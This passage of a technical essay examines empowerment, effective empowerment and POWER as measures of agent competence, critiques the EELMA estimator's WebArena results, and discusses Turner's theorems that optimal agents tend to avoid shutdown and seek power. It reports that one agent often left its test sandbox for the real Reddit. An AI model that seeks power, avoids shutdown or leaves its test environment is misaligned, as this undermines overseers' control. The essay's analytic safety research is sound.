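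If only the program's own moves were counted, ten moves against an opponent's ten would score the same as ten against one, although the difference in moves is 0 in the first case and 9 in the second. This is an anecdote about one program, which combined that difference with other features and learned its weight, so it doesn't show that mobility alone measures skill. Hibbard takes it as a warning that an AI system pursuing almost any goal could gain by reducing the options of those it competes with, including people. An evaluator who records only the agent's own options would see the agent's gain but not the options others lost.

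### How far ahead to look

A longer horizon can reverse the ranking of two situations. For example, one agent is in the middle of a closed room of nine cells, and another is in the corner of a very large hall. Both can step in four directions or stay put, and nothing is random.

| Horizon | Cells reachable in the small room | Empowerment (bits) | Cells reachable in the hall | Empowerment (bits) |
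|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.17 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.17 | 10 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 9 | 3.17 | 21 | 4.39 |

The small room is better for two steps and worse from the third onwards. Dividing by the number of steps doesn't make different horizons comparable, because the agent in the hall has 1.58 bits per step at a horizon of one and 0.88 at a horizon of five.

The choice of discount factor can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent has four actions at each of the next three steps and then dies, while another has two actions at every step forever. With α = 1 and β = 0, their occupancy values are 2.43 and 1.39 at γ = 0.5, but 3.76 and 6.93 at γ = 0.9. The order switches at about γ = 0.79.

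With a very short or very long horizon, different situations have similar empowerment. Salge and colleagues note that at one step, an agent locked in a tiny room can have the same empowerment as one in an open field. At 100 steps, an agent in a maze of 100 cells can reach every cell from every other, so every cell has an empowerment of 6.64 bits. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. An agent that senses every action it has taken has the same problem, because each sequence of actions then counts as a separate outcome.

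Nobody has a general rule for finding the useful range in between. If an episode has a natural end, such as the last move of a game, the evaluator can look that far ahead. For some physical systems, *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) finds that a characteristic horizon may emerge from the dynamics alone. Where neither applies, plotting the measure over several horizons is more informative than reporting one number, because the plot shows where the rankings change.

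Steps may also differ in length. Five steps take half a second for a robot that acts ten times a second, but five seconds for one that acts once a second. The horizon can be set to the same number of steps to compare the robots' decisions, or to the same length of time to compare what they can get done. Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to report the sampling period along with the horizon, so that readers can tell which comparison was made.

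### Dividing by the maximum

Evaluators can divide each score by the highest value possible in its environment, so that every result lies between 0 and 1. They can then average over many environments without the largest ones dominating.

The result doesn't show how much there was to control. A room with one light switch scores 1 if the switch works, and so does room A with its four destinations. A place's score can also change because of something far away. Over one step, a corner of the small closed room has 1.58 bits and the centre has 2.32, so the corner scores 0.68. If a designer adds a lift with 32 destinations in another part of the building, the maximum becomes 5 bits and the corner's score falls to 0.32. The maximum is also hard to find in a large environment, because the evaluator may have to search every state.

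Another possible divisor is the logarithm of the number of action sequences, which empowerment can't exceed when the agent commits to its actions in advance. It is easy to compute, but it makes the score depend on duplicate actions again. If a designer duplicates every action in room A, empowerment stays at 2 bits, but the divisor rises to 3 bits and the score drops from 1 to 0.67.

Takahashi and Hayashi divide empowerment by energy instead and report bits per joule. The result depends on which energy they count. Suppose a robot uses 10 joules just to stay on and 1 more to exert 2 bits of control. It achieves 0.18 bits per joule of total energy, or 2 bits per joule of extra energy. The ratio can also become enormous when the energy counted is close to zero, so they prefer to report the highest empowerment available at each energy limit.

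These divisions are all acceptable, but each discards the size of the original quantity. Publishing the raw bits as well takes little extra work and lets readers undo the division.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence holds for any formula. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and claim that every measurement of it is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments the observer makes first. They argue that each of their four conditions for counting as an agent requires such a commitment.

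An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A person holding a stick may be one system or two, depending on how the person is using it. A learning program's boundary might enclose the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to meet this condition, while a wall falling after a wrecking ball hits it does not. But Abel and colleagues cite earlier work on causal models in which whether something meets this condition depends entirely on which variables the observer includes.

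The condition about goals is harder to define, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs a further criterion to exclude these cases, such as whether the supposed goal helps predict what the system will do.

Finally, an agent must adapt to what it encounters. A fixed rule that maps each input to an output counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

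Where the evaluator draws the agent's boundary directly affects these measures. In the slippery corridor, where one step in ten goes the wrong way, an agent had 0.53 bits of empowerment. Suppose the cause is a faulty motor rather than a wet floor. If the boundary contains only the controller, its commands are the actions and empowerment is still 0.53 bits. If the boundary also contains the motor, the actions are the actual turns of the wheels. Each turn always has the same result, so empowerment is 1 bit. The narrower boundary is better for testing software that will run on several robots, and the wider one is better for finding out what the wheels and the floor allow.

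*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It instead proposes examining how a system processes information internally, and restricting agency to systems capable of the highest of three classes of processing.

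The objection seems too strong. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and two people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer. The comparison is imperfect because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but no rule converts 2 bits under one description of a room into 3 bits under another, so the calculation has to be redone.

In arguing for frame-dependence, Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but several boundaries can be plausible without being equally good for a given purpose. They acknowledge that their case is purely philosophical so far, without a proof, a formal definition of a frame, or a settled principle for choosing one. Some results also hold across many changes of frame. For example, renaming or duplicating the actions in room C leaves its empowerment at zero. An evaluator can therefore repeat a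 comparison under several reasonable frames and place more trust in a ranking that holds under all of them.

### What a report must state

Takahashi and Hayashi end up with a checklist for reporting bits per joule. A similar list for open futures would include:

- **Quantity:** which measure the evaluator used, in bits or nats, with any weights such as α and β.
- **States:** what the state records and how finely, which descriptions count as the same, and whether the agent can observe all of it.
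- **Actions:** the full list in every kind of state, including absorbing ones, how the evaluator treated duplicates, and where the agent ends and its environment begins.
- **Noise:** where the transition probabilities came from, whether random seeds were fixed, and how the other agents behaved.
- **Horizon:** its length in steps and in time, or the discount factor, whether the measure covers whole paths or only final states, and whether the agent could react along the way.
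- **Normalisation:** the divisor, if there is one, and the raw value.

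## Scoring the agent instead of its situation

However carefully an evaluator fixes the states, actions, noise and horizon, empowerment still gives a fool and an expert in the same place the same number. Effective empowerment drops the maximum and uses the agent's own policy π:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[I(A;S^*\mid s)\big].$$

Here A is the agent's action in state s, S* is a later state, and the average is over the states the agent visits. To draw S*, the evaluator lets the agent continue and stops it after each step with probability 1 − γ. The delay has a geometric distribution, with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) of lasting k steps and a mean of 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten at γ = 0.9. The agent follows its own policy throughout, so S* depends on its later actions as well as on A.

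Song and colleagues average over visited states, as in this formula. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Vivek Myers and colleagues, uses a discounted sum of the terms instead. If every action carries 0.2 bits, the average is 0.2 bits and the discounted sum at γ = 0.9 is 2 bits, so scores from the two papers are not on the same scale.

### Four doors

Mutual information also equals the uncertainty about the action minus what remains once someone has seen the later state:

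$$I(A;S^*\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S^*,s)\;\le\;H(A\mid s).$$

The subtracted term can't be negative, so effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the agent's own choices. An agent that always takes the same action in the same state therefore scores zero, however good or bad that action is.

Suppose an agent stands in a room with four doors, each leading to a different cell. The evaluator picks a target cell at random and tells the agent which one it is. The agent goes through one door and stays in the cell behind it.

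| Agent | Reaches the target | Score if the state leaves out the target (bits) | Score if the state includes the target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes door 3 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses a door at random | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| Walks to the target | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Always takes the next door after the target's | 0% | 2 | 0 |

If the state leaves out the target, the expert's choices look random, and the expert scores the same as an agent that chooses at random. If the state includes the target, the expert's choice is certain, and the expert scores the same as the agent that always takes door 3. Neither definition of the state separates the expert from the agent that always gets it wrong. To tell those two apart, an evaluator has to compare the chosen door with the target, as tests for goals do.

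The score does detect one kind of incompetence. An agent that picks one of the four walls between the doors at random and walks into it has 2 bits of action entropy but no effective empowerment, because it stays in the same place whichever wall it picks.

Song and colleagues put goals in the language model's prompt to get varied behaviour, but their estimator leaves those goals out and uses only what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed later. A competent agent's score therefore depends on the variety of tasks in its prompts, even though the formula needs no list of tasks. If the evaluator only picks targets behind doors 1 and 2, the expert's score falls from 2 bits to 1, while the random agent still scores 2. If the recorded state contained the whole prompt, a language model set to pick its most probable output every time would always score zero.

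### Why a longer delay helps

With a delay of one step, effective empowerment can't distinguish an agent that sticks to a course of action from one that keeps changing it. Consider two agents on an endless line, each of which moves one cell left or right at every step. One flips a coin at every step to choose its direction. The other flips a coin once and keeps going in that direction. For both agents, the first action gives 1 bit of information about the agent's position after one step.

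After two steps, the coin-flipper is at −2, 0 or +2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, which is 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If we know that it first went right, it is at 0 or +2, which leaves 1 bit, so its first action carries only 0.5 bits of information about its position. The agent that keeps its direction is at −2 or +2, and its first action determines which, so that action carries 1 bit. The coin-flipper's first action carries 0.31 bits after three steps, 0.22 after four and about 0.08 after ten, while the other agent's still carries 1 bit.

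The second agent has this advantage only when it chooses its direction. If the state records past moves, its direction is known after the first step, and its later actions carry no information. Over ten actions with a two-step delay, it averages 0.1 bits per action, compared with 0.5 for the coin-flipper. The ranking reverses again if the line is a very long loop, the agents start at random places and the state records only the current cell. The cell then doesn't reveal the second agent's direction, so each of its actions carries 1 bit.

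### A floor under average reward

Effective empowerment can give a random agent and an expert the same score. The main theoretical argument for expecting it to track competence anyway comes from Myers and colleagues. They studied a robot that helps a person by raising the person's effective empowerment, without guessing what the person wants, and asked when this would also raise the person's reward.

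Their model gives the person a random reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. The person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the long-run reward to expect after that action. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at a high β the person almost always takes the best action. Let J be the person's long-run reward, averaged over the random reward functions. The theorem is that for γ close enough to 1,

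$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

where ℰ is the discounted total in nats and e is 2.718. Turned round, J is at least e√ℰ/β, so the average reward has a floor that rises with effective empowerment. Song and colleagues restate the theorem for a single agent and take their hypothesis about language models from it.

The proof links an action to the distant state through the person's goal. In the very long run, a single action no longer affects where the person is, but it is still a clue to what they want, which determines where they spend their time. An action therefore can't carry more information about the distant state than it carries about the reward function. That information is limited because the person chooses noisily. If every Q lies between 0 and 1, the entropy of a choice among k actions is at least ln k − (β/e)² nats, so the choice can reveal at most (β/e)² nats about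 the reward function.

To include the reward, the proof then multiplies β/e by the average reward before squaring. The average is at most 1, so this tightens the limit. But the tighter limit doesn't follow in general. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and β = 1. The person picks the good action 73% of the time, which reveals 0.111 nats about which one it is. That exceeds the tighter limit of (0.73/e)², or 0.072. The theorem might still hold under its other assumptions, but the printed proof doesn't establish it.

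Those assumptions are also demanding. Myers and colleagues draw the reward function so that, apart from a shift and a change of scale, every way of dividing a fixed total among the states is equally likely, which means no state is a likelier goal than any other. On a shopping website, this would make people as likely to want an error page as the checkout. They note that other distributions can work, but need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want.

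Every state must also be reachable from the start. The proof relies on the stronger condition that, for a given way of behaving, the chance of being in each state in the distant future doesn't depend on the present state or action. That condition usually fails where the agent can't undo an action, such as falling into a pit, deleting a file or sending an email. Evaluators often care most about these actions, because one choice determines everything that follows. An environment that keeps resetting to random states satisfies both conditions, but then much of the measured future lies beyond the reset. With episodes of 20 steps and γ = 0.99, a future state sampled for an action at the first step falls in a later episode 82% of the time, where the action can't have affected it.

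The theorem also depends on β and requires the agent to know its reward function and respond to it in the assumed way, so it presupposes much of the competence that an evaluator wants to measure. Nor does it give a common scale for agents with different values of β. An agent with ℰ = 0.04 and β = 1 has a floor of 0.54, while one with ℰ = 0.16 and β = 4 has a floor of 0.27, half as high despite four times the effective empowerment.

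"Close enough to 1" doesn't specify a value for γ. If the distant future doesn't depend on the present action, that action's influence must fade with time, as it did for the coin-flipper. Moving γ towards 1 therefore also shrinks the quantity being measured. Myers and colleagues used γ = 0.9 in their experiments.

### The bonus for randomness

The most serious problem is what J contains. In the version by Song and colleagues, it is

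$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t)-\frac1\beta\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

The second term gives the agent a bonus for improbable actions, as the occupancy principle does. Let H be the discounted total entropy of the agent's choices. The bonus adds H/β to J, and so adds H/e to the right-hand side of the theorem. Effective empowerment can't exceed H, so the left-hand side is at most √H. When H exceeds e², about 7.4 nats, √H is smaller than H/e, so the inequality holds even if the agent receives no reward.

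An agent that picks one of four doors at random at every step passes that point easily. At γ = 0.9 its H is 13.9 nats, so the left-hand side is at most 3.7, while the bonus alone is 5.1. With the bonus included, the theorem holds for any agent that acts randomly enough for long enough, and it gives no guarantee about reward.

Myers and colleagues call J a "soft" value and their objective "MaxEnt", terms that normally imply an entropy bonus, but their formula for J contains only rewards. Without the bonus, the result would be useful, but it depends on the doubtful step in the proof.

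Their experiments are better evidence. In the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated person prepares dishes while a robot moves ingredients around. In a cramped kitchen, the person's reward was 91 with a robot that maximised the person's effective empowerment, 69 with a robot that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the reward. The empowering robot also did best in the other two kitchens. These results show that raising effective empowerment can help someone who already has a goal and some idea of how to reach it, but not that ranking different agents by effective empowerment would give the same order as ranking them by reward.

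### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead of bits. They define the *POWER* of a state as the average, over random reward functions, of what an optimal agent could earn from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

V*_R is the highest discounted reward that any policy can collect under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state, s, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

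Suppose a room has n doors, each leading to its own cell where the agent stays permanently, and the reward in each cell is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The highest of these rewards averages n/(n + 1), so that is the room's POWER.

| Doors | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 4 |

If each door instead led to a random cell, POWER would be 0.50 and empowerment zero, however many doors there were. In rooms this simple, either number can be calculated from the other. Going from 4 doors to 16 doubles empowerment but adds little to POWER, because the best of four cells is usually quite good already. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the conjecture that, for environments in general, some function of empowerment is a lower bound on POWER.

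Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment because POWER depends on whole paths. They describe two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon. In one, the agent can choose an early stop and a later stop independently, while in the other the two choices are tied together. An agent that wants a particular early stop and a particular later one is better off with independent choices, and POWER reflects this. They accept that measuring empowerment over whole paths might fix the problem.

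POWER is also a property of the situation, and it can overstate what people are able to do. For example, some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. In their example, an agent can end up in one of five final states, each with a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random gets an average reward of 0.50. The average rises to 0.75 when the agent knows how to reach three of the states, and to 0.83 when it knows how to reach all five.

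In the room with four doors, this version gives 0.5 to both the agent that always takes door 3 and the random agent, 0.8 to one that walks to the best cell and 0.2 to one that walks to the worst. Effective empowerment does not capture these distinctions. The drawback is that the evaluator must give the agent each goal and measure how well it does, which amounts to running a benchmark with randomly generated tasks.

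### Do most goals favour open options?

Turner and colleagues also proved that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. Their result applies when one action leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of the futures behind another action, and neither set can be reached any other way. If we rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the first action as favour the second.

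For example, suppose an agent can shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of four cells. If it cares only about its long-run average reward and the rewards are independent and random, each of the five final states is equally likely to be the best, so shutting down is optimal for 20% of reward functions and entering the room for 80%. For the same reason, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying early in Pac-Man, including ones unrelated to the game's score. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that later work extends these results to some agents that are not optimal and to agents that learn their own goals.

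An action can lead to more POWER without being the best choice. In one example, a step towards three possible final states leads to a POWER of ¾, and a step towards only two of the three leads to a POWER of ⅔. The second step is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because the agent needs the first only when the third final state is the best.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that these results depend on how the states are defined. The shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 16 states and the room still has four cells, the best final state is in Dreamland 80% of the time, so most reward functions now favour going there. If this correctly predicts what agents would do, designers could make them harmless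 by giving them access to Dreamland. But the prediction may be wrong because any sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, in which case counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

It seems right that every formal result depends on modelling choices, and that the conclusion only has to hold under the plausible ones. But the theorem doesn't establish which choices are plausible, so someone has to judge that separately.

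Thorstad also argues that what an agent would do with swapped rewards is weak evidence of what it will do with its own. A person who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Each crime added to the list increases the number of swaps that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some swaps may be likelier than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they add that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find. The Dreamland objection applies both to predicting what AI systems will try to do and to measuring what they can do. The objection about swapped rewards matters more for prediction, because an evaluator measuring ability chooses which goals to test.

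The word "power" is also disputed. In this theory it means only the ability to achieve goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent might use it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

### When the ranking depends on the goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much of this holds under weaker assumptions. The earlier theorems assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. Tarsney instead gives the agent a random *utility function*, which scores each final outcome, and requires only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about.

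If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it, and almost certain to if it extends the set in every direction, as extra money might. But real options usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no general notion of power can then rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. Power does predict more about the choices of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

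Suppose there are five outcomes. Option X lets an agent choose reliably between two of them. Option Y lets it aim at any of the five, but one time in five it misses and gets an outcome at random. If each agent wants one particular outcome and hardly cares about the rest, 60% choose Y, because X doesn't offer what they want. If each agent instead wants to avoid one particular outcome, they all choose X, because it lets them avoid that outcome for certain. Neither population favours any outcome overall, yet they choose differently, so saying that agents have "random goals" doesn't fully specify their goals.

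POWER makes the distribution of goals an explicit input, which readers can see and vary. Turner and colleagues note that if shutdown is the only rewarded state, it has the highest POWER. Effective empowerment has no such input, so the choice of goals enters only when someone treats the score as a sign of competence. Myers and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but a helpful assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

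Even giving every state equal weight can favour an inept agent. Suppose there is a lamp with seven settings behind door 4, and the state records the setting. Seven of the ten final states are then behind door 4. If each state is equally likely to be the target, an agent that can work the lamp but always takes door 4 succeeds 70% of the time, although it still can't choose between doors.

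## Estimating the score for language-model agents

A language model acts by writing text and usually receives the results as text. In a small grid, an evaluator can estimate effective empowerment by counting how often each later state follows each action. But web pages and conversations rarely repeat word for word, and a state that occurs only once provides only one action and one outcome to count. Song and colleagues developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) to address this problem. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 and believe it is the first method to estimate effective empowerment directly from text interactions over many turns.

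### From transcripts to bits

EELMA has five steps:

1. Run the agent many times and record what it observed and did at each step.
2. Pick a step from one of the runs, then pick a later step from the same run after a random delay. This gives a state s, an action a and a later state s*.
3. Convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers from a pretrained network that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A small extra network shortens each list to 32 numbers.
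4. Train two scores. One of them, f(s, a, s*), should be high if s* is likely to follow that action in that state. The other, g(s, s*), ignores the action.
5. Subtract g from f for every sample and average the differences.

To learn f, the networks have to match each state and action with the right later state. They compare the real later state with others from different runs, in batches of K = 256. Training reduces the InfoNCE loss,

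$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{f(s,a,s^*)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f(s,a,s_j)}},$$

which falls as the real later state scores higher relative to the others. The networks learn g in the same way, but without the action. In bits, and up to a constant, successful training gives

$$f\approx\log_2\frac{P(s^*\mid s,a)}{P(s^*)},\qquad g\approx\log_2\frac{P(s^*\mid s)}{P(s^*)}.$$

P(s*) is how common the later state is across all runs. It cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the logarithm of the factor by which the action made s* more likely.

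Suppose an agent starts in one of eight rooms with equal probability. Each room has four doors, each leading to its own cell, so there are 32 cells. The agent picks a door at random and stays in the cell behind it. Knowing the room and the door raises the probability of the correct cell from 1/32 to 1, so f is 5 bits. Knowing only the room raises it to 1/4, so g is 3 bits. The agent's effective empowerment is the difference, 2 bits.

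Training the networks takes about four hours on one graphics processor. In the web-browsing tests, training added about 5% to the cost of running the agents, and the estimates stabilized after about half the data.

### Why an estimate can be negative

Training doesn't fully determine f. Adding 0.3 to the score of every candidate for a given state and action multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the loss doesn't change. The same is true of g. When EELMA subtracts one score from the other, the difference between their arbitrary offsets remains as a bias.

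Song and colleagues write the offsets as constants, but the loss only compares candidates for the same state and action, so it would also allow a different offset for each state-action pair. The bias could therefore be larger for one agent than for another, which would matter when ranking them.

True mutual information is never negative, but EELMA's estimates sometimes are. A single sample can correctly be negative. Suppose each door in the example leads to its own cell nine times in ten and otherwise to one of the room's other three cells. An agent that takes door 3 and lands in cell 1 has reached a cell that its action made less likely, so the sample contributes −2.9 bits. But the true average over all the outcomes of an action can't be negative. Song and colleagues attribute negative averages to limited data and to the approximation.

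### Checking the estimates by counting

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games in which they could also count outcomes. In Gridworld, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid had to reach a random goal cell. Immovable boxes enclosed the agent in one version and left a route open in another. In a third, the agent could move the boxes that enclosed it. In Tower of Hanoi, the agent had to rearrange four disks on three rods to match a random target, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4o-mini played Gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Tower of Hanoi, for a total of 800 runs.

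The estimates for individual states had *rank correlations* of 0.80 to 0.94 with the values from counting. A rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers, and equals 1 when the orders match. The differences between states also made sense. Estimated effective empowerment was very low when the agent could only move back and forth between two enclosed cells, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, arrangements with disks spread over several rods scored higher than those with all the disks on one.

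The counted values, which the paper calls ground truth, are also estimates. If an agent visits a state twice, takes a different action each time and happens to end up in different places, counting gives 1 bit even if the actions did not affect where it ended up. A 5 by 5 grid with an agent and four interchangeable boxes has 265,650 possible arrangements, so some of the counts are probably based on very few visits.

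The main reason to use EELMA instead of counting is that the same state can be described in different words. To test this, Song and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rephrase each observation. The table shows the typical error for a state (the root-mean-square difference from counts with fixed wording) and the average score, both in bits.

| Method | Gridworld error | Gridworld average | Hanoi error | Hanoi average |
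|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed wording | – | 0.134 | – | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.158 | 0.223 |
| Counting, rephrased | 0.302 | 0.011 | 0.438 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, rephrased | 0.048 | 0.155 | 0.127 | 0.025 |

In Gridworld, EELMA was as accurate with rephrased text as with fixed wording, while counting failed on the rephrased text. The Tower of Hanoi results contradict each other. EELMA's average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, which is 0.27 bits too low, but its reported root-mean-square error was only 0.127 bits. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average, so the two figures can't have been calculated over the same states with the same weights. The main text calls EELMA robust to rephrasing, but the appendix says that its estimates degrade substantially in Tower of Hanoi.

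The rephrasing may be part of the cause. In one example, the small model described a rod holding disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as holding "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". Song and colleagues conclude that EELMA's accuracy depends on how well the text preserves the underlying state.

The error also depends on the embedding network and how it is trained. On rephrased Gridworld text, the typical error was 0.107 bits, about four-fifths of the average score, when Song and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed. It fell to 0.056 bits when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Training collapsed when they adjusted all the network's weights or just its last two layers. With LoRA, the smallest of three networks had the lowest error, 0.034 bits.

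Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score the states directly. Its answers were 10 to 25 times too high, which they see as a sign that language models confuse varied outcomes with control. However, they asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of a number of bits, and gave 3.25 as an example of a good answer. That example is 24 times the true average for Gridworld and 11 times the one for Tower of Hanoi, so the comparison doesn't show how well a language model could do with the right scale.

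### Reasoning, memory and model size

Next, Song and colleagues changed the agent and checked whether its effective empowerment and reward rose and fell together. They used the four-disk Tower of Hanoi and a 4 by 4 grid with six movable boxes.

Removing the instruction to reason step by step had the largest effect, lowering effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi. Showing the agent its responses from the previous three steps raised its Tower of Hanoi score from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but this pattern did not appear among the Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than cheaper models such as GPT-4o-mini.

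Across these variations, agents with more effective empowerment tended to earn more *discounted reward*, which gives less credit for a success the longer it takes. Both measures were lower in harder games. With more boxes or disks, the agents fell further below the maximum empowerment that the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm gave for the game.

These results are encouraging, but the games suit the measure unusually well. Their goals were random positions or arrangements, which is close to the theorem's assumption that every state is equally likely to be the goal. Walking into boxes also lowers both the reward and the score.

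### Four websites and three models

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents browse working copies of websites to complete realistic tasks, such as finding the price range of a photo printer. Song and colleagues used four of its domains: a copy of Reddit, the code-hosting site GitLab, a shop, and a shop's administration pages. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. The benchmark had too few tasks to train the estimator, so a language model wrote extra ones, which did not count towards the reward.

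The paper reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and discounted reward in every domain except Shopping. It gives full figures for three of the models:

| Domain | Model | Success rate | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.42 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.51 |
| GitLab | o3 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.38 |
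| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.36 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.46 |
| Shopping Admin | o3 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.36 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 |
| Shopping | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 |

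Pearson correlations over just these three models are 0.94 for GitLab, 0.86 for Reddit and 0.83 for Shopping Admin. These match the published range, so each published correlation seems to be calculated from only three points. Even if the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, three points would have a correlation of at least 0.83 about one time in five. The three domains don't provide independent evidence, because they involve the same models and GPT-4o has the highest effective empowerment in all of them.

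The choice of reward matters even more. On Reddit, o3 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-4o (18 of 105, compared with 15 of 106), but its effective empowerment was lower (0.39 bits, compared with 0.71). Discounted reward also ranks GPT-4o higher, because its successful runs took 13.6 steps on average and o3's took 19.7. After discounting, a GPT-4o success was worth about twice as much as an o3 success.

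If we use the success rate instead of discounted reward, the correlation is 0.84 for GitLab but only 0.19 for Reddit and 0.29 for Shopping Admin. In Shopping it goes from −0.11 to −0.99. These figures also rest on three points each, and a difference of three successes on Reddit is too small to show that o3 is the better agent. But the same evidence can look strong or weak depending on whether speed counts. Discounting is reasonable because the theorem behind the score concerns discounted reward, and effective empowerment gives less weight to distant states. But someone choosing an agent to handle refunds overnight might prefer a slower one that finishes more of them.

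Song and colleagues trained the estimator three times for each model and domain. The standard deviations were between 0.008 and 0.063 bits, so random variation in training the estimator doesn't explain GPT-4o's lead on Reddit. But they used the same recorded runs all three times, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the score would change if the agents did the tasks again.

### Shopping, and an agent outside its sandbox

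In Shopping, effective empowerment had almost no relationship with discounted reward. GPT-4o had by far the highest effective empowerment but the fewest successes. Song and colleagues suggest that the hard part of these tasks was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right pages, so an agent could move around the shop easily and still misread a price range. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Comparing tasks that involve prices with tasks that don't would be one way to do so.

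On the copy of Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B did poorly at the tasks, yet its effective empowerment was similar to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, or about 40%, it went to addresses outside the test environment. Of these visits, 57% were to the real Reddit, 21% to a blank page and 18% to Reddit's help pages. The other models left less than half as often.

The paper calls this "jailbreaking", although it looks more like confusion between the copy and the original. The agent really was choosing among many different pages, so its actions carried information about what it would see later, but none of this helped with the tasks.

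A safety evaluator would want to know if an agent had left its test environment, but couldn't tell from the score alone. Qwen's score was ordinary, and the researchers found its cause by examining the addresses Qwen visited.

### Customer service and the cost of doing nothing

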